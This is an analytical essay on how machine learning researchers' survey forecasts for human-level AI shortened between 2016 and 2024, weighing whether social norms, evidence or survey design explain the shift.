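# What machine learning researchers' shortening AGI forecasts show about the earlier consensus

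## What is claimed about the researchers' shortening forecasts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about when they expect machines of roughly this kind. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers surveyed in 2016, which on average gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that a larger group, asked in the autumn of 2023, put the 50% date at 2047, fourteen years earlier. A December 2024 survey put it at 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

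Some people who worry about the risks of AI treat this as a confession. On their reading, researchers never had good grounds for placing AGI decades away. They placed it there because that was the respectable thing to say, until the systems of 2022 and 2023 made it hard to go on saying. Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Machine learning researchers put AGI decades away.
2. AI systems then improved faster than those researchers expected.
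3. The researchers moved their dates closer.
4. So their earlier view was not calibrated.
5. So group norms, and not each researcher's own judgement of the evidence, held the earlier view in place.

The first three lines are claims about events, which records can in principle confirm or refute. The fourth is an assessment of how well people judged, and the fifth is a claim about why they judged as they did. Either of these last two can be true without the other. A forecaster with no colleagues to please can still be badly calibrated, and a group whose members all repeat what the senior people think may be well calibrated if the senior people know their subject.

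### What the researchers were forecasting

The dates 2061 and 2047 are forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues defined HLMI more strictly than an earlier survey, which had required only machines that could carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The forecasts are for when HLMI will be feasible, not when companies will adopt it.

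In 2016 a separate group of respondents answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so their forecast should be close to the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But the forecasts were 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for FAOL. The claim that researchers put AGI "decades away" therefore relies on the HLMI question.

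The earlier "consensus" was an average of widely differing forecasts. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2061 is the year the average curve crosses 50%, not a date that most of the 352 respondents had in mind. On the same curve, the chance of HLMI within nine years was 10%. The 50% date was 30 years away for respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years away for those who took it in North America. Researchers also knew that they differed. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, and 46% answered "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

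### What each step needs

Showing that systems improved faster than researchers expected requires dated predictions about particular abilities, recorded in advance. Much of the dispute is about scaling, which means improving AI systems by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to existing methods. Its proponents hold that ability keeps rising as these inputs grow, with little need for new ideas. The standard example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. A researcher's embarrassment afterwards is poor evidence of what the field had expected from it.

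The claim is that researchers shortened their forecasts, but the average forecast in the AI Impacts surveys could also have shifted because different people answered. AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, and it expanded from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain, so one wet day does not show that she is miscalibrated. To show that the researchers of 2016 were miscalibrated, we would want many forecasts with known outcomes. Nobody can score their probability curve for HLMI yet, because HLMI has not arrived.

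The claim about group norms needs evidence that people influenced one another, and people tend to confuse three ideas here. Suppose that in 2016 a researcher forecast AGI for 2060, that evidence from the next few years should have moved her forecast to 2045, and that she now says 2057.

- She may be *herding*, which is fitting her stated view to other people's. Either she takes her colleagues' dates as information, or she privately thinks 2045 and would rather not look foolish.
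- She may be *anchoring* on her own past estimate: she starts from 2060 and adjusts too little. This needs no colleagues at all.
- In both cases she is *underreacting*, which means only that her forecast moved less than the evidence warranted, so that later revisions will tend to go the same way.

Underreaction is a pattern in the forecasts, and herding and anchoring are two possible causes of it. Repeated surveys in which the forecast date keeps getting closer might reveal the pattern, but they could not identify its cause without further evidence. The five-step argument depends on the cause being social.

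### Who argues this, and how much of it

The best-known version of the social explanation is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The title comes from a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned calm. Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members believe. In his account, each student tries to look calm to avoid seeming panicky, and believes the others really are calm. He argues that a fire alarm works by making it socially safe to leave, and that nothing will make it socially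 safe to react to AGI in the same way.

Yudkowsky's direct evidence about forecasts is an anecdote. At a conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a high score on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had no model of progress behind their long timelines, since anyone who could use a model to rule things out for decades should easily be able to do so for two years. He described their earlier statements as "socially desirable verbal behavior" meant to damp down hype.

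The inference from the silence is reasonable, though it rests on one panel, and people do hesitate to commit themselves in public when a stranger asks. The other piece of evidence, the gap between HLMI and FAOL in the 2016 survey, is weaker. Yudkowsky attributes the gap to people sensing which answer is desirable when they cannot estimate the real one. A commenter under the essay offered a more mundane explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when four occupations would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be automated especially late. One of the four was "AI researcher", for which the median answers ran from 80 to 124 years depending on region. Someone who has just given such an answer can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. The gap does suggest, as the commenter granted, that respondents had not thought long about the matter, but it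 does not favour a social motive over the order of the questions as the explanation.

Yudkowsky also claims much less than the five steps. He wrote six years before the 2023 survey and had no large revision to explain. He holds that hardly anyone can time such a development more than a year or two ahead, and that most talk of AGI, both as near and as far, is not based on a model. Anyone who accepts this cannot treat 2047 as the corrected figure. He did describe a scenario, which he called made up, in which many striking results make it acceptable for sober people to say that AGI is perhaps 15 years away. If something like this happened in 2023, the norm for what researchers can say may have changed without much change in the quality of their judgement.

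Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accuses his own field of "various forms of denial" in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He discusses arguments he has read or heard from colleagues, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He also discusses a report in which a panel of the AI100 project stated that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He finds no argument for this in the report and suspects that the main reason for it is tribalism, an instinct to unite against what looks like an attack on AI.

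Russell is offering a hedged social explanation of why people dismiss the risk and why some called superhuman AI impossible. The researchers in the 2016 survey did not call it impossible; they gave it even odds by 2061. Russell also responds to the view that superhuman AI is too far off to matter, but he does not contest the date. He answers that if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He therefore suggests a motive that could have distorted forecasts, but gives no evidence that it did.

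The essayist Gwern makes the harshest version of this criticism in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after the release of GPT-3. He says that AI researchers "have no coherent model of how AI progress happens", learn nothing from failed predictions, and care mainly about calming the public and staying respectable. He also says they would make the same public statements whether or not scaling led to AGI. If so, those statements give a listener no evidence either way. Gwern thus combines the claim of bad calibration with the claim about norms. Two years later, he judged in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that his thesis had held up.

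It is less clear that Gwern's account of the researchers has held up. His evidence is what they said publicly, in articles and on social media, where their reputations were at stake, but the 2016 survey was confidential. Grace and colleagues found that the researchers' HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which should not have happened if they learn nothing from failed predictions. Gwern also concedes that GPT-3 surprised him, because he had expected the gains from scaling to be tailing off by about that size. He followed the scaling research closely and had no stake in the field's respectability, yet he made a milder form of the same mistake, so respectability cannot be the whole explanation.

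In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes how his own forecast shortened. He had thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress on deliberate reasoning, the ability his own papers had described as missing. This progress probably took little change in design beyond more computing power and more or better training. He now estimated that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence.

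Bengio's case fits the first three steps almost perfectly and, unlike most of the evidence, follows the same person before and after the change. It supports the last two steps less well. Bengio does say that the arguments he had accepted for setting the risk aside were common in the field. But the psychological force he describes is mostly private. He says people want to think well of their life's work and brush aside the thought that it may do harm. He uses this to explain why he neglected the danger, but he gives an ordinary reason for changing his forecast, which is that he saw systems do things he had not expected.

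None of these four writers makes the whole argument. Yudkowsky and Gwern make the claim about norms but do not discuss the revision of forecasts. Russell suggests a motive but does not discuss the forecasts at all. Bengio describes a revision, but he mostly explains it by evidence.

### Three explanations for the late dates

If the AGI dates researchers forecast in 2016 were too late, group norms are one possible explanation. Had norms caused the error, researchers should have said different things in private and in public, or changed their answers once prominent colleagues had made it safe to do so. Models of herding make these predictions more precise.

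Another explanation is that the researchers read the history of their field sensibly. AI has a long record of failed promises and of "AI winters", the slumps in funding and interest that followed. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Gwern quotes with admiration, wrote in 1998 that research on intelligent machines had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years. Someone who knew that record had good reason to discount the next announcement. Moravec, however, blamed the stagnation on a lack of affordable computing power and expected progress to speed up as the price fell. The history therefore allowed at least two readings, and this explanation depends on whether the researchers of 2016 had grounds for preferring the slower one. It also overlaps with the explanation from norms, because past failures can be evidence against short timelines and also make them awkward to voice. Yudkowsky lists bad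 memories of AI winters among the reasons for that awkwardness.

Another explanation is that AI progress may simply be too hard to forecast. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting, and that experts in other subjects have forecast poorly too. In 2017 they were a little more hopeful. They wrote that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been strikingly regular, and that AI experts could use similar regularities. If difficulty is the explanation, forecasters with no reputation in machine learning to protect should have done about as badly as the researchers, and the researchers' wrong forecasts on narrower tasks should be a mix of too early and too late.

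## How far did the forecasts move?

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, run by another team that included two of the people behind the 2016 survey. Together, the surveys give five forecast dates for HLMI and four for FAOL.

| Fieldwork | Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
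|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | ESPAI | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| September–October 2019, part in March 2020 | Zhang and colleagues | 296 | – | 2060 | – |
| June–August 2022 | ESPAI | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | ESPAI | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | ESPAI | 1,580 | – | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016, 2022 and 2023 dates come from the comparison in Grace and colleagues' report on the 2023 survey. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio, and the numbers of ESPAI respondents from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059, but small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. Each date is based on answers from fewer people than are listed in the respondents column, because AI Impacts gave each person only some of the questions. In 2016, 259 people answered about HLMI and 97 about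 FAOL, compared with 1,714 and 774 in 2023.

The forecast date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. That change is too small to be meaningful, because the 2016 answers alone give 2057, 2058 or 2061, depending on how one combines them. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months". Over the next fourteen months it moved another five years earlier.

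GPT-3 appeared during the flat stretch. Zhang and colleagues finished collecting answers in March 2020, shortly before its release, and AI Impacts collected its next set two years later. Both surveys got 2060. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out. They asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier target than every task, which AI Impacts asked about, so it should have drawn an earlier date. Perhaps researchers became a little more optimistic between 2019 and 2022 and the change of definition hid it. But there is no sign in these numbers that the field took GPT-3 as evidence that its dates were badly wrong.

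The drop followed ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The same months brought two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI and the first serious moves towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Researchers therefore got new evidence about what AI could do while the public mood changed around them. The argument about group norms depends on separating the effects of these two changes, which surveys taken before and after cannot do.

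The FAOL date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, from 2138 to 2164. Judged by FAOL alone, researchers would appear to have grown more sceptical during the years that included GPT-3. The date then moved 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024. Grace and colleagues tested the 2023 drop among respondents who saw one of the two versions of the question, and found that chance would rarely produce one so large (p = 0.005). The rise before it is harder to trust because only 97 people answered in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

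The answers to the two questions have moved in the same direction since 2022, and the gap between them has narrowed. The FAOL date was 104 years after the HLMI date in 2022 and 56 years after it in 2024. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

The early end of the forecasts moved much less. The average curve from 2016 reached a 10% chance of HLMI in 2025, and the 2023 curve reached it slightly later, in 2027. The time between 10% and 50% fell from 31 years in the 2022 curve to 20 years in the 2023 curve. Researchers had allowed for a small chance of HLMI in the 2020s all along, but by 2023 they had moved a good deal of probability from later decades into the 2030s and 2040s.

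### Dates and distances

A date that stays the same gets closer every year, and this makes the flat stretch harder to interpret than it looks.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that HLMI, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving in each year. In 2016 she gives it even odds of arriving within 45 years, or by 2061. Her yearly chance *p* has to satisfy (1 − *p*)^45 = 0.5, so it is about 1.5%. If six years pass without HLMI and she learns nothing else relevant, her yearly chance is still 1.5% and even odds are still 45 years away, so her forecast moves to 2067. Repeating 2061 at that point would count as shortening her forecast, because it would mean she had raised her yearly chance to about 1.8%.

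Measured like this, in years still to go, the surveys run as follows:

- 2016: 45 years
- 2022: 38 years
- 2023: 24 years
- 2024: 18 years

The forecast shortened by 7 years between 2016 and 2022, by 14 years between 2022 and 2023, and by 6 years between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 drop is still the largest, but the forecast no longer appears to have been static before it.

She may not be the right comparison, because another forecaster could think of HLMI as a long construction job that will be finished in about 2061. He expects the years before then to pass without HLMI, so when some of them do, he has no reason to change his date, and saying 2061 again in 2022 would not be a revision.

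The average curve from 2016 looks more like the first forecaster's. With a constant yearly chance and a 45-year median, she would reach 10% after about seven years, and the average curve reached 10% after nine. A curve that puts that much probability on the near future should shift several years later if six years pass without AGI. The researchers disagreed a lot, though, and the average could look like this even if few of them reasoned this way.

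AI Impacts asked some people how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and others how likely it was within a given number of years, but asked nobody for a calendar date. Researchers who repeated a stock answer of "45 years" would therefore have forecast 2067 in 2022. They forecast 2060, which is weak evidence against Gwern's claim that the field learned nothing. The forecast horizon shortened by only 7 years over 6 years, though, and the respondents were mostly different people from those in the earlier survey.

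### Whose forecasts moved

The regional figures suggest that the average fell more because some people moved a lot than because everyone moved a little. In 2016, respondents educated in Asia in effect forecast 2046, a year earlier than the date the whole sample gave in 2023, while those educated in North America forecast 2090. The difference was still there in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues found that respondents with an Asian first degree expected a wait about half as long as those with a North American one.

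By 2023 the gap had shrunk, with respondents who took their first degrees in Asia giving a date 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The overall date was 2047, so the date for everyone else can't have been later than 2058. The comparison with 2016 is inexact because North Americans are only part of that group. But if their date was close to the rest of the group's, it was about thirty years earlier than in 2016, while the Asian-educated respondents' date was at most ten years earlier.

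"The earlier consensus" is therefore a less accurate name than it sounds, because a large part of the field was already giving the 2023 answer in 2016. Grace and colleagues noted at the time that many of these people were studying or working outside Asia, presumably alongside colleagues who forecast dates decades later. If a professional norm led researchers to forecast later dates, it had little effect on this group.

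The regional figures still compare different people. Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by writing again to all 352 respondents from 2016. They got 84 replies and could match 49 usable ones to the same person's 2016 answers. These people answered the original question, with the strict definition of HLMI. The year by which their combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in the 2019 survey.

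The only respondents in this record who were surveyed twice moved their forecasts later, by 14 years. The constant-chance forecaster would have added about three of those years just because time had passed. The other eleven would reflect real pessimism, but with so few people a shift this large could easily arise by chance, and the tests that Zhang and colleagues ran could not rule that out. In this panel, 14% of those who replied had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. This makes the panel less representative of the field, but it cannot explain the change, because each person's forecast is compared with their own earlier one.

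The third step of the five-step argument was that individual researchers moved their dates closer. For the years before GPT-3, the one direct test doesn't support this, though it covered only 49 people, too few to conclude much from. For the years after 2022, the series has no direct test because each round of ESPAI drew a new sample. Bengio's account shows one researcher changing his mind in that period, while the surveys show only that the average forecast changed.

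### Forecasts for narrower tasks

In both 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower milestones, in almost the same words each time. If researchers had seen AI systems do better than expected, their dates for particular abilities would presumably have moved earlier along with their date for HLMI. They did, but by only 1.0 years on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI. The dates moved earlier for 21 of the milestones and later for the other 11.

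Researchers hardly changed their minds about anything specific, but they changed them a great deal about the vaguest and least checkable question on the survey. At first sight this looks suspicious, because it is roughly what one would expect if the change had more to do with mood, or with what it was acceptable to say, than with evidence.

Much of the contrast, however, comes from the different lengths of time involved. A researcher who decides that AI is progressing 1.5 times as fast as she had thought should cut every remaining wait by a third, which is nearly 13 years for something 38 years away and 2 years for something 6 years away. The HLMI wait fell from 38 years to 24, a cut of a little over a third. The two surveys were fourteen months apart, so a task whose date moved one year earlier had become a little over two years closer. That is also a cut of just over a third if the task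 had been 6 years away in 2022, or about a fifth if it had been 10 years away.

Most of the milestones were in this range. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, some of them new, and respondents gave the great majority at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. A single belief about faster progress could explain a fair part of both movements. It does not explain all of it, because a general speeding-up should not move a third of the tasks later, unless those shifts are mostly noise or small slips. Still, comparing 1 year with 13 greatly exaggerates the mismatch.

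The 2019 survey is more puzzling because its narrower forecasts moved and its HLMI forecast did not. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. For example, the 2019 respondents gave even odds that an AI would write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list by 2034. Zhang and colleagues put the 2016 figure at 2059, while Grace and colleagues had originally published 2049, so the date came forward by either 25 or 15 years. Dates for composing a Top 40 song and for assembling any LEGO set also came forward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the forecast for the novel may reflect progress with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

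Yet the forecast date for HLMI barely changed. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the 2016 answers using their own method, they got 2058, compared with 2060 for the new sample. Those dates were 42 and 41 years after the respective surveys.

This combination is defensible. HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, so its date depends on the slowest ones, and a researcher might never have expected writing novels to be among them. The difficulty of wiring a house, for example, could keep HLMI decades away however well machines wrote. But researchers may instead have noticed that language was progressing faster than expected and failed to consider what this implied beyond language. Both readings imply the same numbers for 2019. They differ over what should have happened in 2023, when the news was again mostly about language models and this time the date for HLMI did move. A researcher who held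 the first view needed some further reason to think the slowest tasks had come closer, such as the apparent generality of the new systems. The surveys do not record whether respondents had one.

### Surveys before 2016

Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 expert surveys on the timing of human-level AI, the earliest published in 1972, long before AI Impacts ran its own. All the combined forecasts fell after 2030, and most fell between 2035 and 2050. Zhang and colleagues observed that the dates had drifted later from 2016 onwards, with most falling between 2040 and 2070.

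*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the best-known of the earlier surveys, which questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median answer gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040. The figure of 2061, often used as the starting point for the story of shortening forecasts, was therefore about twenty years later than the median from three or four years before.

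It is hard to know how much of that is a real difference of opinion. Müller and Bostrom used a looser definition, which the 2016 survey tightened, and Grace and colleagues warned in 2017 that looser definitions should give earlier dates. But Zhang and colleagues also used an easier definition than the 2016 survey's and still got 2060. Respondents may pay less attention to definitions than the people who write them do. Müller and Bostrom also surveyed different kinds of people, which can matter at least as much as the definition.

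A second survey gave similarly late dates. In 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh put an almost identical question to a broader range of experts. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine learning researchers in their own 2016 survey.

The surveys don't fit well with the idea that researchers had always put AGI safely out of reach and were finally forced to bring it closer. In December 2024 researchers gave 2042, about the same date Müller and Bostrom's experts had given twelve years earlier. The wait had still shortened a lot, from about 27 years to 18, and the 2024 researchers were forecasting something harder. But anyone who explains the late dates by a norm also has to explain why that norm shows up in the surveys of 2016 to 2022 and so much less in earlier ones.

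## How much of the movement comes from the way the surveys were done?

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date from survey answers, and the result depends on how it worded the question, combined the answers and chose whom to invite. Any of those decisions could have made the date too early or too late. But a decision could have produced the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 only if it affected the two surveys differently, and AI Impacts kept most of its method the same.

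### From three answers to one date

Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities framing, which asks how many years until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half get the fixed-years framing, which asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the team fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers, then averages all the curves.

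A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, which together set how far off the event is and how widely its probability is spread. Suppose a respondent in 2023 gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 34% within 40. These answers almost exactly fit a constant chance of about 1% a year, which a gamma curve can represent. Her fitted curve therefore reaches 50% after 66 years, in 2089, and 90% after 219 years, though she gave no answer about either date. A log-normal curve, another common choice, also matches her three answers to within one percentage point, but it reaches 50% after about 75 years and 90% after about 540. The 50% and 90% dates attributed to her therefore depend on someone else's choice of curve as well as on her answers about the next 40 years.

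This matters less for the HLMI date than for the FAOL date. AI Impacts calculates the average forecast for 2047 by averaging every respondent's fitted probability for that year, which was 24 years away in 2023. In the fixed-years framing, that falls between the 20-year and 40-year questions, so the curve only interpolates between two answers. The same was true in 2022, when the 50% date for HLMI was 38 years away. The 50% date for FAOL in 2023 was 93 years away, but the fixed-years questions stopped at 50 years, where the median answer was a 10% chance. For the half of respondents who got the fixed-years framing, the curve supplied every probability after 2073.

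In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts replaced answers of "never" with the largest number of years any other respondent had given. In its 2023 survey, it replaced them with 100 million years. Grace and colleagues report that the size of the substituted number made no difference to their 2023 results.

### What a different analysis changes

Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, varying each step of the calculation. AI Impacts published his report and recommended it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

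Adamczewski found that many of the gamma curves fitted badly. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points, and the original fitting method often matched only two of them. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. When he replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the average curve hardly moved. Using other families of curve also made little difference.

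The averaging method matters more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 0%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. AI Impacts uses the mean, so a confident minority can raise the early part of the curve, and people who say "never" can lower the late part. With the median, the curve starts lower, rises faster and ends higher. The two curves cross near the middle, though, and Adamczewski notes that his method gives 50% dates very similar to the original ones when HLMI and FAOL are treated separately.

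What moves the 50% date is his decision to combine HLMI and FAOL, with equal weight, into a single forecast:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He recalculated the published FAOL date of 2116 as 2110. The combined 50% date is 26 years later than the HLMI date from the same survey, a gap twice as large as the drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023.

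Adamczewski recommends reporting that researchers think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, rather than giving a 50% date, because a single year hides how unsure they are. He combines the HLMI and FAOL questions because readers who get two results will choose the one they like. Of the first 20 articles he found citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

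That is a good reason to distrust the usual headline, but the combined forecast is also weak because it averages two sets of answers that are decades apart, so its middle is a date that neither question produced. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining them is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. In his analysis, the date depends heavily on how one defines the result. But he reanalysed only the 2023 survey, so we can't tell whether the drop from 2022 would have been larger or smaller under his method.

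### The same question asked two ways

AI Impacts assigned the two framings at random, so a difference between their results has to come from the form of the question. In 2023, a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities answers and 34 years away in the fixed-years answers. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year revision it might help to explain.

The framing effect appears in the raw answers, before any curve is fitted. Respondents asked when HLMI would be 50% likely gave a median answer of 20 years, while those asked how likely it was within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%. The fixed-years framing also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, and it does so for narrower questions too. The surveys were not designed to find out why, but people may treat the years in the question as a hint about the sensible range, or they may be reluctant to give high probabilities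 to anything within a few decades.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger, at 69 years in 2023, even though an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues point out two differences between the questions besides the wording. FAOL came after a series of questions about particular occupations, and only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference looks big enough to explain a 69-year gap, though the order of the questions may have had a real effect.

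AI Impacts asked each person only one of the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the two groups were random samples of the same population. If researchers had a settled view of when machines would be able to do all human work, both groups should have given roughly the same answer.

Adamczewski mentions in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", and this seems close to the truth for most respondents. When Grace and colleagues asked people how much thought they had given to the timing of HLMI, only 7.6% said "a great deal". Someone who has never worked out a date has to come up with one when asked, and will base it on whatever the question provides.

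The fifth step of the argument is that group norms kept researchers from changing their earlier view, which assumes that they had a definite view. Most of the respondents whose answers produced the 2061 date may have had only a vague sense that HLMI was a long way off, so it is misleading to picture them defending a particular date against the evidence. They could still have got that vague sense from colleagues, and people without a considered answer may be especially likely to give a respectable one.

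Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to go, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is a crude check, since an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything, but it suggests that the HLMI answers fit better with what researchers reported about their own work than the FAOL answers do.

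### Can an unstable answer show a real change?

AI Impacts asked about HLMI and FAOL in nearly the same words each time, so a change in the answers to one question may be real even if framing effects make the answers themselves unreliable. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads five kilograms too heavy will still show that someone has lost weight, provided its error stays the same.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL has not stayed the same, however. It has narrowed with each survey since 2022, while the ratio between the two waits has been much steadier:

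| Survey | Years to a 50% chance of HLMI | Years to a 50% chance of FAOL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 122 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 38 | 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 18 | 74 | 4.1 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast waits for HLMI and FAOL both fell by a little over a third. If the FAOL wording makes people's forecast waits about four times as long, the 13-year drop for HLMI and the 48-year drop for FAOL are the same proportional change. That would also explain why the gap between the forecasts narrowed, even if no one noticed that the two questions are nearly equivalent. Forecasts from two random groups, who answered differently worded questions, shortened in the same proportion, so the 2023 drop is unlikely to have been a quirk of the HLMI question.

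The same check fails for 2016 to 2022, when the wait became 16% shorter for HLMI but 16% longer for FAOL. The small FAOL sample in 2016 may explain the difference, but the two questions together don't clearly show movement in either direction. Forecasts seem slightly more optimistic over those years only if HLMI is considered alone.

AI Impacts changed the order and flow of some questions between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which weakens the comparison. If question order helps explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, the new order could also have moved the forecast dates, though it would be odd for it to shorten the expected time to both by the same fraction.

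### Who was asked and who replied

In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, the two largest machine learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it added four venues, some of which cover AI more broadly, and invited everyone it could reach. If researchers at the added venues expected HLMI sooner, the average forecast would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

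Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML with those from the four added venues. The two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by only three months. Their dates for FAOL differed by 6.3 years, which is small compared with the 48-year drop in that forecast. The new venues can therefore account for no more than a few months of the 13-year drop in the HLMI forecast.

The population at NeurIPS and ICML was also changing. The median respondent had worked in their area for only five years, so many 2023 respondents can't have been in the field in 2016. Newcomers alone would not have shifted the average much. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between HLMI forecasts and either time in the field or number of citations, though they had only about 200 people for each comparison.

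A change in the regional mix could have mattered more, since the gap between Asian-educated respondents and the rest was 11 years in 2023. But even if the Asian-educated share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points since 2022, a very large change for fourteen months, the average would have moved by only about two years. In 2016, the gap between Asian-educated and North American-educated respondents was 44 years, so a similar change in the mix over the next six years could have moved the average by as much as nine years. Changes in the mix could therefore have affected the flat stretch from 2016 to 2022 more than the drop that followed.

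The response rate to AI Impacts' surveys was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In 2024, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The 15% for 2023 leaves out addresses that did not work. With those included, the 2023 rate was 14%, so the fall to 2024 is a little smaller than it looks.

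Critics suspect that people who take advanced AI seriously are more likely to reply, which would make the field look more worried than it is, and perhaps make it seem to expect advanced AI sooner than it does. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace, who leads the survey, accepts that AI safety researchers probably do reply more often but argues that there are too few of them to matter. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and in 2023 respondents could earn $50 for about 15 minutes' work, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end.

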